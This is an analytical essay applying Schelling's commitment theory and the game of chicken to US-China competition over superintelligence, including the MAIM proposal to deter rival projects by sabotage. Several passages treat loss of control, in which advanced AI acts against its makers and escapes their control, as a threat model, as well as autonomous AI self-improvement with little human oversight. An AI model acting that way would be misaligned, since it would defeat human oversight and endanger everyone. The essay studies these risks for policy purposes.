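# Commitment Tactics and the Rationality of Irrationality in Great-Power AI Contests

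## The game of chicken and what is at stake in the AI race

A commitment tactic is a step by which one side in a contest removes its own option to yield, or makes yielding worse for itself, so that the other side will yield instead. The idea comes from Cold War strategic thought, and the American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for one of its consequences, that a government can sometimes gain by seeming, or being, unable to act sensibly later. In the 2020s, scholars and policy analysts began to apply these ideas to the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

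The tactic rests on Schelling's (1960) view, set out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, that most conflicts are bargaining situations. Two rivals want different things, but some outcomes, such as a nuclear war or a strike that bankrupts the employer, are worse for both than others, so how well each does depends on what the other decides. Schelling was describing how calculating players would behave, and he allowed that the description might be a good approximation of real conduct or a caricature of it. The same caution applies to the small game below.

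### The game in one table

In the game of chicken, two drivers steer toward each other on a narrow road. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die. Each driver most wants to hold straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. In the AI rivalry, holding straight corresponds to "race" (push on toward superintelligence) and swerving to "restrain" (hold back). The first number in each cell is side A's payoff and the second is side B's.

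| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 (crash) |

The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured what a government would gain or lose in any of these cells. The game is chicken because of their order. Racing alone (4) beats mutual restraint (3), which beats yielding to a racer (2), which beats the crash (0).

An outcome is stable (game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium) when neither player can do better by changing only its own move. Mutual restraint is not stable, because either side could switch to racing and get 4 instead of 3. Mutual racing is not stable either, because either side could back off and get 2 instead of 0. The two stable outcomes are those in which one side races and the other restrains. Nothing in the table favors one of these over the other, so the contest is over which side gets to race.

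There is one more equilibrium, in which each side chooses its move at random. Suppose B races with probability *p*. If A restrains, it gets 3 when B restrains and 2 when B races, an average of 3 − *p*. If A races, it gets 4 or 0, an average of 4 − 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and by symmetry the same holds for B. So each side races one time in three, and both race and crash one time in nine. Each averages about 2.67, less than the 3 each would get from mutual restraint.

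The mixed-strategy equilibrium makes more sense as a statement about beliefs than as a literal description of governments, which don't decide at random whether to race. If A thinks the chance that B will race is above one in three, A should show restraint, and if it is below one in three, A should race.

A worse crash makes both sides more careful. If the payoff in the bottom right cell falls from 0 to −6, the average payoff from racing becomes 4 − 10*p*, which equals 3 − *p* when *p* is 1/9. Each side now races one time in nine, and they crash one time in 81. (For any crash payoff *X* below 2, *p* = 1/(3 − *X*).) Both players' average payoff rises slightly, to about 2.89, because crashes are so much rarer.

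### Why having fewer options can pay

Suppose A visibly gives up its option to restrain before B chooses. In the standard illustration, a driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. A's commitment removes the top row of the table, so B can either race and get 0 or restrain and get 2. B restrains, and A gets 4.

The option to restrain hurts A here, whereas in an ordinary decision an extra option can't hurt, since a person can always ignore it. As long as A is free to restrain, B has a reason to race and hope that A will be sensible. A therefore gains by giving up that option.

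A can commit itself to racing without completely destroying its option to restrain. Suppose A would incur a penalty of 2.5 whenever it restrained, perhaps because its leaders had promised at home never to do so. Restraining would then give A 0.5 if B restrained and −0.5 if B raced, while racing would give it 4 or 0. A would therefore race whatever B did, and B could work this out. Any penalty above 2 has the same effect. B also doesn't have to be certain that A will race. In the original table, B yields once it thinks the chance of this is above one in three. With the crash at −6, anything above one in nine is enough, so a worse crash makes both sides more cautious and also makes it easier to frighten the other side into yielding.

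The trick works only if B sees the commitment and believes it, and making that happen is harder than throwing away a steering wheel. B must also still be free to give way, because if B has bound itself in the same way, both get 0.

### What racing, restraining and crashing would mean for AI

Real policies are less clear-cut than the two moves in the table. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) define racing as continuing development with standard safety measures and pausing as a temporary halt to make safety as high as possible. They acknowledge that continuing development with more attention to safety would be a more realistic option. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner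 and Moon (2025) instead have countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. They also model a less advanced target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance.

The difference between the 4 and the 2 is the value of getting there first. Abraham and colleagues list influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. The side that comes second can still adopt the technology later and may share in its economic benefits. The size of that difference is uncertain. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI will neither make a disarming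 first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable nor provide a perfect defense against one. If he is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI can't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and coming second is less bad than talk of a decisive victory suggests.

The crash could take several forms. Besides the ordinary fear of losing, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a conflict that might turn nuclear and a future in which "AI itself wins the race". The latter is loss of control, meaning advanced AI acts against its makers' aims and they cannot stop it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) also name great-power war and loss of control, and add the undermining of liberal democracy.

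War might come well before superintelligence does. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues that a government may attack because it fears its rival is about to acquire the means of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically unrealistic. The crash could also be a ruinous race in which both sides spend heavily, skimp on safety and end up level, with more accidents and misuse to deal with. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks companies are already cutting corners in this way. Kreps disagrees with him about speed. She thinks the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI when states misjudge each other, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. On her view, it isn't clear that mutual racing should have the lowest payoff in the game.

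The analogy with the road is weakest in that a head-on collision takes two drivers who refuse to swerve, whereas a single careless project might be enough to lose control of a superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public cost, one that falls on the developer and the rival alike. In their model, a state that wins the race without pausing has a 15% chance of catastrophe. For two equally capable states, with fairly little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas imply a chance of about 12% if one state races and 15% if both do, so yielding adds very little safety. They chose the 15% based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on disasters of this size, and they warn that such studies carry a lot of uncertainty. Whatever the exact figure, the 2 for yielding in the table has to include the chance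 that the rival's project ends in disaster for everyone.

### Who the players are

The players in the payoff table are usually the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues justify leaving everyone else out by pointing to how concentrated computing infrastructure and talent are. But private firms build most of the systems in question, so Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their firms do. This assumption matters because a government can choose restraint in the game only if it can make its companies hold back. Other countries may also mistake a company's spending for national resolve when the motive is ordinary profit.

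Governments aren't single decision-makers either. Roussel and colleagues mention the "nested games" inside a country, such as the US presidential election every four years, which may push a ruling party toward short-term policies that work against the country's long-term interest.

It's also uncertain whether both players think they're in this game. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, only Washington so far appears to be spreading the story of a race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models, while China may be more interested in getting AI into wide use. There is some evidence that China is racing too. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence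 with more than $53 billion of investment. But a firm's roadmap doesn't settle what the Chinese government wants. If that government isn't racing for superintelligence, an American commitment to race would be aimed at an opponent that isn't in the game.

### When the game fits

Chicken describes the AI rivalry only if each side would rather yield than have both race. In the table, the payoff for mutual racing (0) must be lower than the payoff for yielding to a racing rival (2). A government that prefers the risks of a two-sided race to living with its rival's lead isn't playing chicken. Its best response to a racing rival is to race, so no show of determination will make it yield. Commitment tactics depend on both governments ranking these outcomes as chicken requires, and scholars dispute whether they do.

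Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad loss of control would have to be for a state to pause even though its rival races. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the same low uncertainty as before about what superintelligence requires, their formulas put it at nearly nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. With moderate uncertainty, the figure drops to a little over two. Chicken faces a further difficulty because, at both settings, a state that feared loss of control this much would already prefer to pause if its rival paused, so it would no longer be tempted by the payoff of 4 for racing alone.

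In the RAND model, the type of game depends on whether a country's expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the cost. Being first is worth *A* to a country, being second is worth *B*, and if either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has some chance *x*, below one half, of being first. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller, there are two stable outcomes: both hold back or both accelerate. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate has no reason to hold back, because acceleration by one country already imposes the full cost *c* on both. Abraham and colleagues conclude that chicken is generally unrealistic under their assumptions.

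They also concede that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. If the second country to accelerate adds a further loss *d* for everyone, the game becomes chicken when the gain from accelerating is larger than *c* but smaller than *d*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 1/4, the gain is 2, so the first racer would have to reduce everyone's payoff by less than 2 and the second by more than 2. The best way to judge whether chicken applies is probably to ask how much of the danger comes from the second racer. War between two close rivals, or safety work abandoned under pressure, would count toward *d*. A superintelligence that escapes the control of a single reckless project would count toward *c*.

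The two main alternatives to reading the AI race as chicken are the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the trust game (or stag hunt), in which each side would restrain itself if it were sure the other would too. Each differs from chicken in a side's best replies to its rival's moves.

| Game | Best reply if the rival restrains | Best reply if the rival races |
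|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Race | Restrain |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Trust game | Restrain | Race |

Abraham and colleagues find either of the two, depending on the size of *c*. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, and derives a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of an AI catastrophe is low and a stag hunt when it is higher.

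### Stopping a move and forcing one

Whichever game the two governments are in, it matters whether a threat is meant to keep the rival from doing something or to make it act. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling kept "deterrence" for the first and coined "compellence" for the second. In his example, a driver who parks across the road has made a deterrent threat, and the approaching driver has to decide whether there will be a collision. A driver who finds the road blocked and threatens to ram the parked car is worse off, because he has to be going too fast to stop while still leaving the other driver enough time to move.

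A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline. If the deadline is too short, the other side can't comply, and if it is too long, the other side doesn't need to. "Stop where you are" is a clear demand, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. The side making a compellent threat often has to start inflicting harm before the other side gives in, so it must be able to endure the consequences until then.

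A threat also needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" only works if the other person believes he will be safe if he stops. In deterrence, each day that nobody shoots is evidence that the assurance is good. In compellence, the victim has to believe that one concession won't lead to a demand for another, which Schelling thought was hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping one's word.

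A government that races in the hope that its rival will drop out is trying to compel, which is harder than deterring a rival from starting a superintelligence project. It has to run the risks of its own race for as long as the rival holds out. It also has to specify how much restraint would be enough, whether one halted training run or inspectors in every data center, and persuade a rival that has fallen behind that it won't use its lead to demand more. Technology companies in the United States and elsewhere are already openly trying to build AGI, so much of what either government might want is for the other to stop something already under way.

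## What makes a commitment binding and believable

A government that wants its rival to stop has to convince the rival that the government will keep going. Saying so isn't enough, because the rival knows that if it keeps racing, the government is better off yielding than crashing. The government therefore has to change what it would actually do.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and illustrated this with the sale of a house. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he claims that it is worth only $16,000 to him, the seller might not believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth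 to him. He can prove this commitment by showing the seller the bet.

Apparent weakness can have the same effect. If union leaders have stirred up their members so much that the leaders would lose their jobs for settling below $2, they can't accept less, and the employer knows it. A president whose position is fixed by law can hold firm if Congress won't be back in time to change the law, while one who is free to negotiate may end up conceding.

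Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces Schelling's commitment tactic to negotiations between allies over American foreign aid, which Schelling had worked on under the Marshall Plan. Schelling extended it to military conflict after spending the summer of 1957 at RAND. Fontaine points out that allies regard negotiation as the normal way to deal with each other, while enemies may not. The tactic leaves the other side a choice between a bad deal and no deal, which is safer when both sides want a deal.

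### Leaving the last chance to the other side

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling applied the argument to war. If an army has a bridge behind it, the enemy may keep advancing because it expects the army to retreat. Once the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to attack soldiers who cannot retreat. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to the exposed island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been very difficult. This also committed the United States, which would probably have had to rescue them.

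Schelling borrowed the term "last clear chance" from the law, which holds a party responsible for an accident if it could still have prevented the collision when the other party no longer could. A side that commits itself deliberately puts its rival in that position, as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. Schelling argued that deterrence often depends on giving up the initiative and any options that would be too tempting in an emergency, though governments usually like to have both the initiative and plenty of options.

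The rival must still have a way out. Schelling cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his own men with their backs to an impassable ravine but wanted the enemy to find retreat easy in every direction. In the payoff table, B's way out is the payoff of 2 it gets for yielding. If A threatened to use its superintelligence to dominate a rival that had held back, that payoff would fall, and once it was below 0, B would do better to race. So a government that wants to commit itself to racing also has to make losing tolerable for its rival.

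### How commitments fail

Schelling's argument implies that a commitment must be hard to undo and come before the other side's, and that the other side must see and understand it.

Schelling imagined a society in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is bound absolutely, so the first person to make an offer this way wins. But if people bargain by letter and a promise binds the writer when he signs it, both may sign before either letter arrives and be stuck with incompatible promises. Each therefore has a reason not to sign if he knows the other may already have done so. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) draws the same conclusion about crises, where leaving the last move to an opponent that has already bound itself leads straight to disaster.

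A commitment can influence others only if they know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy humanity if anyone attacks, but does not tell the Americans. Schelling thought that a negotiator's reputation was sometimes the only thing he could pledge, and that it was at stake only if the public knew both what he first demanded and what he finally accepted. By this reasoning, a president who vowed never to slow down a secret AI project would risk little, because few people would find out if he broke the vow.

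Even a visible commitment may be misread. In 1950, during the Korean War, China tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans kept advancing. Schelling couldn't say whether they had missed the warning, misunderstood it or disbelieved it. Slantchev adds that a leader used to totalitarian government may refuse to believe that Congress constrains a president. A real constraint that the rival doesn't believe in can cause the clash it was supposed to prevent. This is a serious problem for any American claim that domestic politics rules out restraint on AI, since Beijing could dismiss the claim even if it were true.

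The other side can also undo a commitment. The seller in Schelling's example could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would gain by accepting, because otherwise the house sells for $16,000 and the third party gets nothing. Betting with a large number of people would make this harder. A rival government can try something similar with the other side's public. *Untying Hands*, a study of how one state can loosen another's commitment, describes experiments in which counterthreats, reassurance and appeals to shared norms could all reduce public disapproval of a leader who backs down.

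The most common weakness in commitments may be vague wording. Schelling argued that if a threat doesn't define its limits clearly, both sides will want to pretend that nobody has crossed them when the time comes to carry it out. The Western commitment to West Berlin was clear because Western troops occupied a precisely defined area, but the commitment to the city as a whole was vague, so when the Wall went up the Western powers could decide that they had no obligation to use force. Schelling also cites a 1950 American plan to give more Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Nobody had settled the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether a country had been rewarded or punished. A promise to "maintain leadership in AI" has the same defect, because a government could slow its laboratories considerably and still say that it was ahead.

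Governments cannot bind themselves just by saying so. Schelling noted that people and nations have many ways of trying to commit themselves, but most are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Who can commit, and how, is therefore mostly a question of fact.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists usually divide the available methods into tying hands and sinking costs, a distinction from Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will face later if they don't follow through. They sink costs when they spend resources at the outset, for instance to mobilize troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes tying hands as commitment and sinking costs as signaling, two concepts that earlier scholars had often confused.

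Fearon's main example of tied hands is audience costs, the punishment a leader faces at home for backing down. If a president publicly promises to defend an ally and then doesn't, voters may punish him for breaking his word, whether or not they wanted a war. Schelling observed in 1956 that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in their ability to tie their hands this way. Fearon built on the idea in a 1994 article, arguing that democracies make more credible threats because their leaders are punished more for failing to carry them out.

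The payoff table shows how much the two methods differ. Suppose that A either accepts a penalty of 2.5 for restraining or spends 2.5 before the game begins. A's payoffs are then:

| Outcome | No commitment | Hands tied (penalty of 2.5) | Costs sunk (2.5 spent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A restrains, B races | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A races, B restrains | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

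As in the earlier example, any penalty above 2 makes A race whatever B does. This holds even if the public would punish A only for yielding when B races, and not for mutual restraint. If B understands this, it restrains, and A gets 4 without incurring the penalty.

A penalty smaller than 2 is riskier for A. With a penalty of 1, A would still yield if it were sure that B would race, but it would yield only if it thought the chance of that was above two in three, instead of one in three. (For a penalty *t*, the threshold is (1 + *t*)/3.) That might be enough to make B yield. If it isn't, and the two sides end up in the mixed-strategy equilibrium, A is worse off than with no penalty. B now races two times in three while A still races one time in three, so they crash two times in nine instead of one in nine, and A's average payoff falls from 2.67 to 1.33.

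Sinking costs doesn't change A's best replies. A loses the 2.5 whatever it does, so it should still restrain if B races, because −0.5 is better than −2.5. Spending can help only by showing B what kind of player it faces. Suppose B isn't sure whether it faces the ordinary A of the table or a determined A, which values racing alone at 8 and a two-sided race at 3, and would therefore race whatever B did. Suppose also that B will race unless A spends something. If B backs off, the ordinary A gains 2 (4 instead of 2) and the determined A gains 5 (8 instead of 3). So if A has to spend more than 2 but less than 5 to make B back off, only the determined A gains by spending, and B should believe the signal and yield.

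The result changes if the determined A wants to win no more than the ordinary A does but fears the crash less. Its payoffs are then 4 for racing alone and 3 for a two-sided race, so B's retreat is worth 1 to it, compared with 2 to the ordinary A. The ordinary A would therefore spend any amount that the determined A would. In this example, spending can show how badly a government wants to win, but not that it is unafraid of disaster.

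Real spending is rarely only a sunk cost or only a way of tying hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens, but also ties hands by improving the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. In the payoff table, this would mean that A's spending also raised its payoff from a two-sided race. If that payoff rose from 0 to above 2, A would race whatever B did. Slantchev finds that bluffing becomes possible when one action has both effects, unlike in models with only one of them. Data centers may also have both effects, since they are expensive to build and make it easier to race.

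### Do governments really tie their hands?

In theory, tying hands looks like the better tactic because it costs nothing when it works. Fearon thought that leaders should generally prefer it to sinking costs where possible, even though it locks them in and makes war more likely. The political scientist Dan Reiter quotes this conclusion but disputes that governments behave this way. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), the introduction to his book on the subject, he argues that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war so much that they keep a way out, even if this makes their threats less credible. When they do want to strengthen a threat, they are more likely to sink costs.

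Reiter examines five supposed ways for leaders to tie their own hands, mostly in cases since 1945: brinkmanship, alliances and public promises, small "tripwire" forces whose deaths would draw their country into war, leaders who are or seem mad, and automatic responses. He finds that crises almost never escalate to war by accident, and that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough for a member to stay out of a war without clearly breaking its word. He argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy didn't intend the troops they sent to Europe to serve as tripwires, which contradicts Schelling's account of Berlin. Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all pretended to be mad, and it failed each time. The Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, didn't give computers the ability to start a nuclear war.

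Reiter thinks more recent crises fit the pattern. *Untied Hands* (2025), his short summary of the book, cites the fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, in which Iran attacked an American base that it knew had missile defenses and left more dangerous targets alone. Earlier, *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) accused Schelling of misrepresenting the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used to illustrate his theory.

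Governments may have risked accidental war without one occurring because the other side gave in first, in which case brinkmanship was working. Reiter tests this with two data sets covering all attempts at coercion that involved nuclear-armed states, and finds no success through brinkmanship, with the Cuban Missile Crisis as a partial exception. This is good evidence against the idea that governments often win by risking accidental war. It is weaker evidence about promises, because a leader can suffer for breaking one without a war.

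The best reply to Reiter is that a state can lose credibility by using a way out of a commitment. Schelling wrote of the Berlin Wall that the United States may have kept to the letter of its obligations, but some people were bound to think that the spirit demanded more, and American credibility suffered. The Vietnam War suggests that a leader can also feel bound by what others expect of him even when the text leaves him free. Reiter says that the Manila Pact, the treaty covering South Vietnam, gave President Johnson plenty of grounds for staying out, and that Johnson understood this. Yet Reiter also says that Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance tied America's hands. Reiter treats the case as an outlier. A loose commitment may also work, since B doesn't have to be certain that A will race. Reiter accepts that governments sometimes tie their hands just tightly enough to make a threat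 credible.

There is still little direct evidence of audience costs. In a favorable note on Reiter's book, the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch calls it a red flag if nobody can find clear cases of the public punishing leaders for breaking a commitment and staying out of a war. A defender of the theory could answer that leaders who expect punishment avoid situations where they would have to back down, so such cases would be rare even if audience costs were real. But this also makes the theory hard to test, and it would be unwise to assume that the public would severely punish an American president for slowing down AI just because he had promised not to.

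Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, and says that leaders may choose differently where inflexibility is less dangerous. How far the argument applies to AI depends on how dangerous leaders think the race is. Leaders who fear superintelligence as much as nuclear war should be just as reluctant to give up the option of restraint, but those who fear it less may bind themselves readily, perhaps for commercial or electoral reasons. So when a government seems to have tied itself to racing, one plausible explanation is that it doesn't expect the race to end in disaster.

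### Testing a claimed commitment

Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a visible tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. The observer can still learn much about a commitment by asking what would be lost if the government backed down, who would lose it, and whether the rival can see this.

A president who vows never to slow down AI would lose support among voters who care about the vow if he broke it. If there are few such voters, the penalty may be far below the 2 that the payoff table requires. The loss would be his own, so it could influence his decision, but his successor might be free to slow down without penalty. Beijing could easily hear the vow but would have much more trouble judging how many votes were at stake.

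A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers faces a large and fairly visible possible loss, but shareholders and lenders would bear it first. The prospect of that loss binds the government only if officials would suffer too, or if the company can stop them from ordering a halt.

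## Red lines against a rival's superintelligence project

A government can try to stop its rival from racing by declaring a limit and threatening to respond if the rival crosses it. The most detailed proposal for such a red line is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and with Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, had already called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, because it relies on each great power's fear of what the other is building.

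### How MAIM would work

MAIM targets any project that might give one state sole control of a superintelligence or produce one that escapes its makers' control. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja explain why states would fear such a project. A state with superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons so quickly that it could disable even its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and no rival would trust a promise not to use those weapons. Loss of control would threaten the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

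The trigger is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing all the work of designing their successors. He and Khoja single it out because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and because humans would have little oversight of it.

The response escalates from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, and then to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to go further.

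If this deterrence works, neither side attempts a recursion because each expects the other to sabotage it. The payoff table gives a rough idea of how likely successful sabotage has to be. A gets 4 for racing while B restrains, and 3 for mutual restraint. If successful sabotage leaves A with 2, because A has lost its project and the money it spent, then A does better to restrain when it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above one in two.

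Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect deterrence to last forever. They hope it can hold off a dangerous project for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Meanwhile, they want rivals to discuss their red lines, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their data centers so heavily that it looks like an escalation.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAD a country retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it strikes before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able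 to gain from striking first.

In Schelling's terms, a threat against a future recursion is deterrence. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning a recursion, so the threat would have to make those companies, or their governments, give up that plan. This makes the threat closer to compellence, which is harder to achieve.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew up a list of conditions for successful deterrence and applied it to MAIM:

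1. The rival can't take the feared action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

Abecassis uses the defense of Taiwan to explain his terms. The United States doesn't say exactly what it would do if China attacked, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. China couldn't conquer the island without crossing that line, and everyone would see it happen. MAIM has trouble meeting most of the seven conditions, and Abecassis thinks its worst problem is that it lacks a clear line that outsiders can monitor.

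### Gradual progress and ambiguous lines

A nuclear launch is a single event that a government can hardly mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no comparable event. A country can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis expects AI to speed up AI research smoothly over time, so there may be no particular day when AI-assisted research becomes recursive.

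Governments could draw the line earlier, at the development of models that can automate research, but that line is hardly any clearer. Training a model to program well will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A ban on the relevant abilities would therefore have to cover much ordinary frontier development, even though MAIM was meant to allow safe progress to continue.

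Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs autonomously engineering the next generation is specific enough to justify a response, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay by Delaney that collects the arguments on both sides, adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

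These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but a blackout and an intruding aircraft are both easy to see. An attacker who blacks out a country knows it has done something drastic, wherever the exact line was. A recursion, however, could begin inside a company's data center without any visible change outside. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague to be useful, including a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI". They would let governments clarify what they mean in continuing talks, and if talks failed, the rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

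Ambiguous threats are also weak against salami slicing, as the payoff table can illustrate. Suppose a project has ten steps, and A thinks that each carries a 10% chance of successful sabotage. The chance that B stops the project is about 65%, so a government that considered all ten steps in advance wouldn't start. But if companies have already taken the first five steps, the chance of sabotage in the remaining five is only about 41%, and A does better to carry on. An ambiguous threat might therefore deter a government from deciding to race but fail to deter one that has reached the halfway point without making that decision.

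Abecassis also worries that a recursion might go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If they are right, a rival would have time to damage the project. But it would first have to notice the recursion, agree on what it meant and persuade its leaders to risk a war, and a few months might not be enough for all of that.

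Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that nobody gains an absolute advantage. If so, there will be no obvious moment to carry out the threat, but also much less reason to make it. MAIM works best when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Delaney argues that China might not notice a very fast American breakthrough in time, while a very slow one might not give the United States a decisive advantage.

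### Knowing when the rival has crossed the line

A government has to monitor a rival's superintelligence project from a distance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state can't monitor without inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but Abecassis notes that this would be unprecedented and that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

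Other critics doubt that governments will be able to see enough of a rival's AI work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM underestimates how hard it is to follow a rival's progress. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might move to underground sites or spread their computing over many locations. Even if everything stayed visible, a rival might be unable to tell how dangerous a particular model was.

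Mazarr and two other RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made the most worrying version of this objection. They predicted that each side would examine the other's AI work with near paranoia, because nobody would know when the critical moment had come. They wrote that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway, and frightened governments may attack on bad information whether or not anyone has drawn a red line. They argue that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections and checks on where their chips are.

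This answers part of the objection, since rivals without red lines would also misjudge each other. But a threat of sabotage gives a government a new reason to hide its projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would protect its data centers, make its progress hard for China to judge and promise massive retaliation for any attack. MAIM's supporters have to persuade governments to do the opposite. Delaney suggests that they might even argue against the strongest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more. That would be hard for a government that also worries about theft to accept.

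Even with good espionage, China might not realize that it should be alarmed by what American companies are doing. Delaney thinks China can probably follow technical developments inside those companies, but that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is harder. He also notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence.

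### Sabotage that only delays

Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences of success will outweigh the benefits. MAIM is mainly a threat of denial. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state from building superintelligence. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. He admits that this is a limited sample.

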